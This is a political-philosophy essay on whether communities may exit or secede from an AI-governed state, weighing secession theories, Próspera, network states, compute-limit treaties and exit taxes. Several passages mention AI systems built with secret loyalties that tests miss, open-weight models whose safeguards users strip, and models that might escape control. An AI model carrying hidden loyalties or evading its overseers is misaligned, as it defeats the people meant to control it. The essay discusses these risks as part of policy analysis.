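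Remedial theories treat secession like revolution, as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. Allen Buchanan, their best-known defender, accepts three grounds for leaving without the state's consent: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation (as when the Soviet Union took the Baltic states), and a state's repeated breach of an agreement that gave a group self-government. At first sight the region has no case, because it has suffered none of these. Buchanan's theory gives states an incentive to treat people justly, since those that do get to keep their territory. But it would also let a state keep people under a ruler they can never remove, as long as the ruler behaved well.

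Under plebiscitary theories, a majority's choice to leave is enough to justify leaving. Christopher Wellman's is the leading theory of this kind. It fits his argument that a state may coerce people in order to rescue them, because people who can protect themselves no longer need rescuing. He requires that a majority in the territory vote to leave, that they be willing and able to run a working state, and that the state they leave can still function.

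The region probably meets these conditions. Wellman compares the state with a parent, whose authority ends when the child can manage alone. The AI system might well govern better than the region's own officials would, but that doesn't give it the right to keep governing a region that can govern itself well enough.

It is less clear why a bare majority should decide. The United States requires much larger majorities to amend its constitution, and breaking up a country is a bigger change than most amendments. Secession could also lead to further secession. If a city of 400,000 inside the region preferred the AI system, its majority could claim the same right to leave the new state. Wellman answers that small territories will usually be unable to run a working state. If AI made government cheaper to run, however, a small city might be able to do so, and the number of possible secessions would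 grow.

Ascriptivist theories give the right to groups that people belong to without choosing, usually nations. David Miller thinks nations have a strong claim to statehood, partly because people share their wealth more willingly with people they see as fellow nationals. If the region resembled Scotland, it would have such a claim even under good human government, so the AI system would make little difference. If its people shared only their dislike of the system, they would have no claim. Critics object that nearly every state contains several nations, often living in the same towns, so giving every nation a right to its own state would encourage ethnic conflict.

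Margaret Moore's theory is more open to newcomers. She defines a people as a group that shares a political identity, has a history of working together, lives rightfully on its land and can govern it. Objectors who had run their own schools and clinics for a generation might meet this definition, even if they started as strangers.

A fourth idea, less developed than the others, fits the objectors' complaint best. People who lose an election can usually take comfort that they may win the next one, but a permanent minority can't, because the state's basic institutions conflict with its deepest values. Anna Stilz argues that if such a group's aims are just, its lasting alienation deserves an institutional response, though usually self-government within the state rather than independence. A region of objectors could then have its own human-run tax office, courts and police under the national constitution.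 It would then lose most of its reason to secede, so self-government is a better first demand than a new state.

### When would AI rule be an injustice?

Under the remedial theory, some cases would be easy to judge. If the system jailed people for crimes it predicted they would commit, or cut off medical care to an ethnic minority, it would seriously violate human rights. If it took over the powers that a regional parliament held under an autonomy agreement, the state would have done roughly what Serbia did to Kosovo in 1989. Buchanan has also considered counting a state's refusal to negotiate with a group that has a reasonable claim to self-government as a ground for secession. That ground might apply if a government refused even to discuss human-run offices.

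The hard case is a system whose only fault is that voters can't remove it. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine periodic elections. If elections continue but no longer decide anything important, the state has arguably violated this right. But it has then wronged all 20 million citizens, so the obvious remedy is to restore everyone's vote. The region could leave only if that failed. A constitution that makes the transfer of power irreversible makes leaving easier to justify as a last resort, because it removes the ordinary ways of restoring the vote.

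Michel Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, argues for another ground for secession. He agrees with Buchanan that nations may secede only after an injustice, but holds that they have a right to internal self-determination, meaning a say over their development and political status within the larger state, and that denying this right is itself an injustice. On his view, an AI system that overrode a nation's own institutions would therefore justify secession even if it made everybody richer. Seymour gives this right only to nations, so it would not help a region whose objectors do not form a nation.

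The risk of violence complicates all these theories. Norway left Sweden in 1905 without a war, and it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians first prove that Sweden had oppressed them. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off mass killing, and people who knew the history could have expected violence. The encyclopedia entry concludes that a majority's wish to leave may be enough where the danger is low, but that only grave injustice justifies leaving where it is high.

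Counting the danger of secession against a region's claim to leave seems right but incomplete, because it could reward threats. A state could weaken a region's claim by promising to bomb any region that left. Violence that the state threatens should count against the state. Otherwise an AI system with a large automated army could cancel everyone's right to secede by threatening to fight.

### What does the law say about secession?

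International law clearly recognises a right to secede only for peoples under colonial rule, foreign occupation or something like apartheid. A 1970 UN declaration may go further. It protects the territory of states that respect self-determination and have a government representing the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". Seymour reads this as permitting secession where a state violates human rights, represents a people unfairly or denies it internal self-determination, but many lawyers read it more narrowly. An AI system that governed everyone alike would not discriminate by race, creed or colour, but it is unclear whether it would represent anyone, a question the drafters had no reason to consider.

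The Supreme Court of Canada's 1998 opinion on Quebec is the fullest judicial treatment of this question. The court said that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. It found that Quebecers were neither colonized nor oppressed, and that they had held many of the highest offices in the country. It left open whether a people might have the right to secede if their state blocked them from any meaningful self-determination within its borders. The imaginary region would have to rely on this possibility and show that its residents were a people.

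The court also found that if a clear majority in Quebec voted to leave, on a clear question, the rest of Canada would be obliged to negotiate. The talks would have to cover the interests of the other provinces and the rights of minorities, and nobody could dictate the result. This approach handles the problems of collective exit better than a right to leave without negotiating, because it gives dissenters and neighbours a place in the process. But it depends on a government that will bargain in good faith and courts that will require it to.

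A group can also declare independence without prior approval. If it controls its territory and wins recognition from other states, the law tends to accept the result. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law, but it did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede. Other states could make recognition conditional on the new state protecting minorities and letting its own people leave.

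A region would do better to settle the terms of leaving in advance. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against constitutional rights to secede, because minorities could use the threat to get their way and avoid the hard work of democratic politics. Buchanan replies that supermajorities and waiting periods can make the threat harder to use, and Ethiopia's constitution contains a right to secede with such hurdles. He adds that an exit clause can persuade cautious members to join a new union. Nobody can know beforehand how handing government over to AI will turn out, so a region could likewise make its agreement conditional on being able to take its powers back after, say, ten years.

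### Living apart inside a state

Many communities want to govern themselves without founding a country, and courts have had to decide how much independence to allow them. *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 ruling that lets the Amish take their children out of school at fourteen, began when Wisconsin fined three fathers $5 each for breaking a law that required schooling until sixteen. The US Supreme Court found that another year or two of high school would do little for the state's aims and might destroy the Amish way of life. It was impressed by the community's three centuries of history and the practical training it gave its young people.

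Objectors to AI could not easily use the same argument. The court said that a purely philosophical rejection of modern values, such as Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have earned the same protection as a religious one. A new settlement of secular objectors would also have no such history. They could still homeschool their children, which every American state allows under its own conditions.

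*Yoder* was a dispute between parents and a state. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, pointed out that only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. He wrote that a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut, and that the court was letting parents decide without asking the child.

The Hutterites are a Christian group who hold all their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what adults may take with them when they leave a Hutterite colony. A colony in Manitoba had expelled members who joined another church, and they asked for a share of the farm they had worked on for years. The court gave them nothing, because they had agreed in the colony's articles that its property belonged to the colony and that departing members had no claim to it. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of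 religion includes freedom to change one's religion, and that a rule under which converts lose everything takes that freedom away.

Canadian tax law treats members in a similar way. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that individual Hutterites owed tax on the value of their keep but not on a share of the colony's profits, because they had no right to any. A Hutterite who leaves at forty may therefore own no property, not even a coat, after more than twenty years of work.

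Courts do insist on a fair procedure. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce another colony's expulsion of several members because they had not been given proper notice or a chance to answer. The judges would not settle questions of doctrine, but they will step in when civil or property rights are at stake, according to a summary of the case by the legal research service Alexi. Even so, a colony that follows a fair procedure can still send someone away with nothing.

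States can also restrict what such a community owns. Alberta once required Hutterites to get the province's permission before buying land for a new colony. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because it concerned property, not religion, though Alberta later repealed it. A government that disliked settlements without AI could similarly restrict them through planning or property law without mentioning the residents' beliefs.

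### Who may leave the leavers?

A community that claims a right to leave can hardly deny it to its own members, but it is harder to settle what they may take with them. If a settlement of 100 adults owns land, buildings and machines worth $20 million, an equal share is $200,000. If ten people left in one year and took their shares, the others would have to find $2 million, perhaps by selling fields they live off. That is a good reason not to divide the property whenever someone leaves, though it does little to justify paying them nothing.

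A fixed payment would be a reasonable compromise. At $30,000 each, the ten departures would cost $300,000, and each leaver could live modestly for about a year. If two people left in a normal year, the community could cover them by setting aside $600 per adult annually. People who had brought in savings could get more. Anyone the community expelled should receive at least as much as someone who chose to leave, or the community would have a reason to push people out.

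A departing member's medical and school records, and the community's AI model if it has one, are easier to share than land because she can take copies without depriving anybody.

People who opposed the departure from the beginning deserve more, since they never agreed to the new rules. In the imaginary region, they could hold citizenship in both the old state and the new one, and receive compensation if new property laws cost them money. AI administration might make it easier to accommodate them than in past secessions, because tax accounts, pensions and medical advice, unlike roads and police, don't have to follow the same rules for everyone in one place. The 40% who liked the AI system could perhaps keep using it for these services, if both governments agreed on who paid.

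Children in such a community have not agreed to its rules. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980, partly in response to *Yoder*, that every child has a "right to an open future", which adults violate if they close off important choices before the child can make them. No upbringing keeps every choice open, since a child who learns one language at home is not learning another. A more modest standard is that an eighteen-year-old should be able to leave and manage. She would need to be able to read, do mathematics and speak the language of people outside, to have met some of them, and to have identity papers. She should also get the leaving payment, even if she has never formally joined. Okin's work on girls suggests that it matters whether daughters, and not only sons, get all of this.

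Under this standard, teenagers in a settlement without AI would have to learn to use it if nearly every job outside involves working with it, perhaps in a few months at a school in the next town. Some would not come back. Parents who want their children to stay may try to persuade them, but shouldn't rely on their being unable to do anything else. The AI-governed state has a similar duty to its own children, whose futures are also closed off if they grow up unable to learn, work or find their way without the system.

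### Próspera

A few groups have tried to found new jurisdictions by agreement with a state. The most advanced attempt is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, which an American company founded under a 2013 law on special zones known as ZEDEs. It shows what happens when a private founder writes a constitution, though it is not an escape from AI rule.

Honduras Próspera Inc. begins its argument with poverty in its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a pleading in its legal dispute with Honduras. The company contends that corruption and unstable laws had driven investment away for decades and that good rules would bring it back. It planned to make money by selling "governance as a service" and developing land. Residents get a bill of rights, low taxes and a legal code adapted from American models. The company also says it brought running water and English classes to the neighbouring village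 of Crawfish Rock, where it claims 40% of people depend on the project.

Próspera does well on consent. Everyone must sign a contract, the Agreement of Coexistence, to become a resident, so Próspera's rulers do not need to infer consent from people staying. *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?*, a company help page by Daniel Frazee, lists annual fees of up to $1,300 for someone who lives there. That is more than a third of Honduras's yearly output per person.

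Próspera does less well at giving residents a voice. The company appoints four of the nine members of the governing council. *Honduras Próspera*, a page by the founder, Erick Brimen, says residents will eventually elect the other five, while Frazee's *Próspera Key Terms* says they choose four and the ninth seat belongs to the chief executive, the Technical Secretary. Under either account, the company's four members can block any new law, because passing one takes two thirds of the whole council, or six votes.

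Próspera also gives landowners additional votes for each square metre they own, according to Good Authority's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025). Brimen reports 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them were physical residents, and the rest were various kinds of e-resident. At one vote per square metre, the owner of a 300-square-metre plot would outvote all 255 physical residents if none of them owned land.

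Residents are supposed to gain power as the place grows. At 10,000 people, they may repeal any rule by direct vote. But changing the council takes much longer. Frazee's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that two thirds of the council must agree before a charter amendment goes to a referendum, and that referendums can change the selection method for only one council seat every seven years. Replacing the company's four seats this way would take at least 21 years and would at first need the support of the company's own appointees.

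Disputes go by default to an arbitration centre that the company helped to found. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* notes that this includes cases against Próspera and its officers, though the parties can agree by contract to use someone else. The centre's judges include retired members of Arizona's courts, who may be fair, but a resident suing the zone would still prefer a court that the company had not helped to create.

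The neighbours had not signed anything, and neither account of whether they were properly consulted is impartial. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, on an Italian activist site, reports that people in Crawfish Rock protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them. The company describes consultations and local support, and its rules forbid it to accept expropriated land.

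Honduras has since withdrawn the legal basis for the project. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022, and on 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges were unanimous on this but split eight to seven over whether the law had been void from the beginning. The company accuses the government of packing the court. Supporters of the zones have weak grounds for this complaint, because Congress removed four judges in 2012 after the court struck down an earlier version of the scheme.

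La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that two years after the ruling, businesses in the zones were still operating without the legal framework that had attracted them. On 21 September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two Próspera officials for treason and usurping public functions. It alleges that one of them had just sworn in the other to a post with powers over tax collection and public order. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company, which is not a party to the complaint, proposed talks the next day. The attorney general says he will listen but must enforce the ruling.

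The company has also taken Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre for investors. It first claimed about $10.7 billion, then reduced this to about $1.6 billion, according to La Prensa's *El costo de la incertidumbre*. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, the tribunal refused Honduras's request to hear some of its objections separately, according to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). The case continues. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not stop pending cases. La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) gives 16 August 2026 as the date of its return.

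The company could win its case and still lose its jurisdiction, because the trade agreement it relies on lets a state that must return property pay damages instead. Such a treaty protects investors' money much better than a community's power to govern itself, and a group of poor objectors with few investments would have little to claim.

### Network states and the choice of lords

In *The Network State* (2022), the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposes starting a new state with people instead of land. An online community forms around a shared moral aim, learns to act together and raises money to buy property in many countries. It links these places through the internet and eventually seeks recognition from existing states. One of his examples is a town that turns off the internet at night, so a network of towns without AI would also fit the plan.

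The network state proposal avoids some problems of ordinary secession. Its members all choose to join, so no outvoted minority has to go along, and they buy their land instead of taking it. But buying land does not give them the right to make laws on it. A network that owned 500 farms in 30 countries would have to obey 30 governments until one of them gave up some authority, and Próspera's experience suggests that a later government might want that authority back. No existing state has recognised a network state.

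The historian Quinn Slobodian criticizes the whole movement in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), which traces how admirers of free markets have promoted special zones, from Hong Kong to Honduras, as a way to get capitalism without democracy. In his account, wealthy people use these zones to escape taxes and regulation while still relying on the states around them. The investors in Próspera fit this picture. la diaria's *Próspera* lists Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman among them. Altman runs OpenAI, so someone who moved to Próspera to avoid being governed by AI companies might feel that they still had influence over her.

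Kevin Carson, in *Exit and Voice*, objects from within the libertarian tradition. He does not oppose leaving, and thinks it is often easier to get round a bad policy than to change it. But he argues that however freely people move, some things, such as a workplace, a housing block or a local power grid, need a single policy. If the people there have no vote, the owner decides and everyone else must submit or leave, so they are free only to choose who rules them.

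Defenders can reply that owners have to compete, so a company that lives off residents' fees will lose money if it treats them badly. People already live contentedly in hotels and rented flats whose managers they did not elect. This is a fair point about places that need their residents, but it is weaker if AI does most of the work and the money comes from elsewhere. It also assumes that people can afford to move. In Ciudad Morazán, a Honduran zone built for factory workers, one owner rents out everything on three-month leases and there is no elected body. The owner can remove a difficult tenant by letting the lease run out, while a tenant who dislikes the rules has to find another home and perhaps another job.

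A stronger reply is that a political voice has often served poor people badly. Many Hondurans could vote but left because their country offered them neither safety nor work. Próspera says it supported 3,500 jobs at its peak, and a well-paid job near home may be worth more to a worker than a seat on a council. This is a good argument for letting such zones hire people, but a weaker one for letting the promoter keep a veto, since the zone could offer the same jobs and give each resident one vote.

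This matters more to people who leave an AI system because they could never vote it out than it does to an investor looking for low taxes. If they moved to a town whose owner they can't remove, they would have the same problem again. Carson prefers federations of small territories in which cooperative work teams govern themselves by direct democracy. A group of leavers could use Srinivasan's method to find one another and buy land, write contracts as explicit as Próspera's, and still run the place as Carson prefers. They would have more trouble raising money, because investors usually want some control over what they fund.

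## Which departures may be limited to protect others?

A group of leavers could raise its own money, buy its own land and give every resident a vote, and still harm people far away. Residents accept the settlement's risks by joining, but outsiders have not agreed to them. Mill wanted people to try different ways of life, but he also thought society could restrain them to prevent harm to others. This exception matters little for most communities, because a badly run farm mainly hurts the people who live on it. It matters much more if a community builds or hosts AI that could kill people elsewhere.

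### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing one. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, almost anyone could have destroyed a city.

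His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

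If Bostrom is right, one careless jurisdiction could be enough to allow a catastrophe. Suppose a new technique let a single person start a pandemic that killed billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would give that person somewhere to work. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Neighbours might see a new state founded by leavers the same way.

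The number of such states matters too. To use invented figures, suppose each jurisdiction has a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe on its territory over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 82% with 200 jurisdictions, but only 14% with 2,000. Someone who sees no harm in one departure might therefore still worry about a general right to found new states.

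Bostrom describes a system that could close the gap. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But it would make exit impossible even for people who threaten nobody, because those who left to get away from AI would still have to wear the tag.

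Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government captured by a bad ideology might also never allow experiments that could reveal something better. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he suggests narrower measures for some threats. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. A community without AI could then live unwatched, as long as it bought any DNA it needed from those companies.

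### Published weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own machines can block a dangerous user, repair a fault or switch the model off. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that a company gives up most of this control when it publishes the weights, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. Anyone with a copy can also try to remove the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

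British and American government testers found that the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but its skill was limited. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 did not run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average.

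Moonshot tried a different safeguard for K3.1 Pro, removing material about hacking from two phases of training but keeping general coding (The News International, *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. The published model still beat its predecessor, probably because a model that writes good software is also good at spotting mistakes in it.

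Moonshot therefore reduced a dangerous skill without eliminating it, and someone with suitable data and enough compute could probably train some of it back. The method has a great advantage for people who want to leave, because they can download the model without a licence, an identity check or anyone's permission, and they lose little that a peaceful community would want.

Leavers also benefit because nobody can recall the weights, so a hostile government could not delete every copy a town had stored. But if a developer recklessly published a model that could help people commit mass murder, governments could no longer rely on controlling training. They might have to police every machine able to run it, perhaps including home computers, which could leave everyone with less freedom to live outside the system.

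### A halt that binds people who never agreed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop AI development before it reaches that point. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models that already existed.

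The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. It would also ban research into more efficient training, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years 16 chips could do what takes 144 today.

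The United States and China would form the first executive council, whose members could amend the treaty by consensus. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a dangerous project anywhere, including in countries that had never signed.

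A state founded by leavers would begin outside the treaty, but the treaty's rules apply to non-members too, so withdrawing would not help. Two governments that the state's people had not chosen would decide what computers they could own. Popular support for the treaty in other countries would not amount to these people's consent. The treaty may have such support in the United States, where 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of people think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

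Still, people may stop someone from endangering them without her consent. Even Locke thought that people without a government had a right to restrain an aggressor. Someone who has never accepted a state's authority may not fire a gun into her neighbour's garden. The dispute is about how closely training a frontier model resembles firing the gun. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

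The case for restricting a particular community depends on how much risk that community adds. The total risk could seem to justify almost any restriction on almost anyone, since with eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million. If large companies keep training such models, stopping one small group may change very little, but if everyone else has stopped, that group's project might account for most of the remaining danger. A halt that binds everyone is therefore easier to justify to people who leave than a ban that binds only them.

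### When safety protects the powerful

Safety rules can also protect large companies from competition, even when regulators sincerely intend them to protect the public. Suppose a licence to run a capable model cost $1 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford it, but the fee would nearly double the $1.1 million AI budget of the imaginary town of 10,000, which might go back to buying the service from the company.

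Secret rules are harder to trust. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 chosen partners instead of releasing it publicly. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one firm made the decision alone. In June President Trump created a voluntary scheme under which AI companies give the government early access to certain models. The tests are classified, and officials sent the detailed framework to a handful of companies without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether rules like these protect the public or the companies that helped shape them.

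The most serious danger of central control is that someone uses it to seize a country. Leaders of coups have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI could take over much of that work. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to institutions, or somebody could build in secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. A small group might also keep for itself the best systems for planning strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A safety regime that put all advanced AI in one place would make a coup easier, because nobody outside would have comparable systems to resist with.

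Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, whereas under a halt nobody would have one to misuse. This is a good answer as long as the governments in charge obey the halt themselves, but it is less reassuring about ordinary repression, because a register of chips and researchers would also help a government find dissidents who ran their own AI.

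Spreading AI widely would not remove the danger of coups. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as hacking skills spread, a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure when it chose. It therefore makes sense to spread ordinary AI widely, restrict only a few dangerous capabilities, and have more than one institution watch whoever holds them.

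Restrictions could also expire unless governments renew them. Forethought recommends this for new global institutions and cites the precedent of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, which began under interim agreements that members started to renegotiate after five years. The MIRI treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. An expiry date would force governments to justify the restrictions again, but it might also tempt them to prepare for a race that would begin when the treaty ended.

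### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make dangerous technology less effective than watch everyone who might use it. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not give more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Air filters slow its spread, pocket testers detect the virus in a room, and ordinary hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. If buildings and computers were this hard to attack, governments would have less reason to fear what a community that had left was doing.

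But protection may not arrive in time. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance argues that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. One objection to Buterin's plan, which he considers strong, is that it might work if powerful AI were 50 years away but not if it were three.

He therefore suggests legal liability for people who use or supply AI that causes damage, and perhaps for the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. Liability restricts nobody in advance, so it leaves people largely free to exit. However, a small community could never pay for a catastrophe, and compensation can't help the people it kills.

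If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not home computers, would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. The same signatures would cover every such chip in the world, so officials could not shut down a rebellious town's servers without also shutting down its neighbours' and the government's.

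### How much exit does each limit leave?

| Limit | What leavers can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on leaving | Nothing outside the system | People can build dangerous AI without going anywhere |
| Compute threshold | Live without AI, run existing models and train small ones | Better methods make small runs more powerful |
| Inspection | Run larger clusters, with less privacy | Inspectors may spy or punish dissent |
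| Identity checks for dangerous capabilities | Use ordinary AI anonymously | Nobody can enforce the checks on a downloaded model |

A ban on leaving is the worst of these, because it traps people who have no interest in AI and does little to stop those who do. A compute threshold is much narrower. Under the MIRI treaty, the imaginary town could run two servers with 16 chips in total without supervision, which would meet its average demand for a 671-billion-parameter model but not its evening peak.

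The eight servers it wanted contain 64 chips, four times the limit, so they would have to go into a monitored facility. The limit has some basis, since 64 H100s running at half their maximum speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, while 16 would need four years. Adapting the model to a hundred million tokens of the town's records would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins. This estimate is based on DeepSeek's model using 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and on training taking roughly six operations per parameter used.

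How much an inspection intrudes depends on its rules. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but only if the executive council agrees unanimously. The inspected country must approve the inspectors and would receive at most 20 such visits a year. A community of leavers would need similar protection. It could also ask for machines that prove what software they are running without revealing what anyone types. Stanger says Apple already uses such machines for some of its AI services.

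Stanger would also sort AI capabilities into tiers. People would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous ones, such as help with making a pathogen, while everything else stayed open to everyone. She compares the check to a driver's licence, which does not require its holder to swear allegiance. Someone who leaves could still use nearly every capability she might want, provided that somebody will issue her a document that the AI company accepts. But tiering only works if someone controls access to the model. Nobody can do that once a community has downloaded the weights, so developers would have to remove the most dangerous capabilities before publishing them, as Moonshot tried to do.

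### When the rich leave

People who leave can also cost their neighbours money without endangering anyone. Imagine a state of 20 million people where AI does most of the work, and the owners of AI companies pay $40 billion of the $100 billion raised in tax each year. If owners who pay $10 billion of that move abroad and stop paying, the state loses about $500 a year for each person who stays. Those who stay must pay more tax or accept less help, and many of them may have lost their jobs to the leavers' machines. Goldstein and Salib's plan to share out the profits of AI depends on preventing such losses.

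Many governments charge an exit tax, which treats emigrants as if they had sold their assets just before leaving. Suppose a founder's shares cost her $10 million and are now worth $510 million. If her country taxes such gains at 20%, she owes $100 million when she sells. Without an exit tax, she could move to a country that doesn't tax gains, sell the shares there and perhaps pay nothing. The exit tax collects the tax on gains that built up while she lived under the first country's laws and used its courts and roads. It is a debt from before she left, like the one a doctor might owe for her training, rather than a penalty for leaving.

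An exit tax becomes a barrier when it takes more than a person would have owed by staying, or when she must pay before she can get at the money. At a 20% rate, someone whose shares in a small private company have gained $500,000 on paper would owe $100,000, even if nobody would buy the shares. Governments can avoid this by exempting modest holdings or by waiting until she sells. Germany lets many people pay in seven yearly instalments. A government that refused to let her leave until she had paid would be using the tax to block her departure.

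Governments have used such taxes to rob or trap people. Germany introduced its Reich Flight Tax in 1931 to stop rich people from moving their money abroad, taking a quarter of their wealth if they emigrated. The Nazis lowered the threshold in 1934 and used the tax, along with other levies, to plunder fleeing Jews. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants a fee for their degrees, often equal to several years' salary. It presented the fee as repayment for their education, but few people could afford it, and it fell most heavily on Jews who wanted to go to Israel.

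An exit tax also brings in money only once. A government that has to fund services every year would do better to tax things that stay behind, such as land, data centres and sales to its residents. An owner could then live anywhere while her company kept paying tax. Poor people who leave don't create a similar problem, since the government may save money when they go.

### Three leavers

When a law restricts a right, courts in Canada, Germany and many other countries ask whether the restriction is proportionate. It must have a legitimate aim and help achieve it. There must be no milder measure that would work as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm to the people restricted. Montana's strict test for limits on computing also includes a check for milder alternatives. When a law restricts people who leave an AI-governed system, only reducing the danger they add should count as a benefit.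 The government should have to produce the evidence, since it usually has more information and power than they do.

The first case is a community that wants no AI. Preventing pandemics and terrorism is a legitimate aim, and Bostrom's freedom tags might help. But the government could instead control the sale of dangerous materials and inspect any laboratories in the community, neither of which would intrude on residents' homes. Compulsory tags would therefore fail the test, as would a ban on leaving. The community should still obey the ordinary law on weapons and infectious disease, and its richer members should pay the tax they owe.

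A town that runs a modest open model on eight servers adds a little more danger. Banning this would achieve almost nothing, because the weights are already public and a criminal could run the same model on rented machines. Closed models are also some months ahead, which gives people outside the town some advantage in defending themselves. But the town's 64 chips could train a new model, so it would be reasonable to make the town register them and admit inspectors. Inspectors who came every three months could catch a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP when it was about a quarter complete. They might miss some smaller runs, which a tamper-resistant meter on the chips could record. The inspectors should have no power to read residents' conversations or to object to the town's politics.

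A community that trains a frontier model is in a very different position. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 23,000 H100s, worth over $700 million at 2025 prices. If experts have good reason to think that the model could escape control or help someone kill millions, the harm would fall mostly on outsiders and nobody could undo it. Inspection would not be enough if inspectors could not tell which models were safe. Other governments may then refuse to sell the community chips and, if it carries on regardless, disable its machines. They must not stop its members from moving away, using older models or living without AI. These governments must also obey the same limit, because if they kept training similar models, it would do little to make anyone safer and would mainly protect their own lead.

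## Could a right to leave be enforced in a world run by superintelligent AI?

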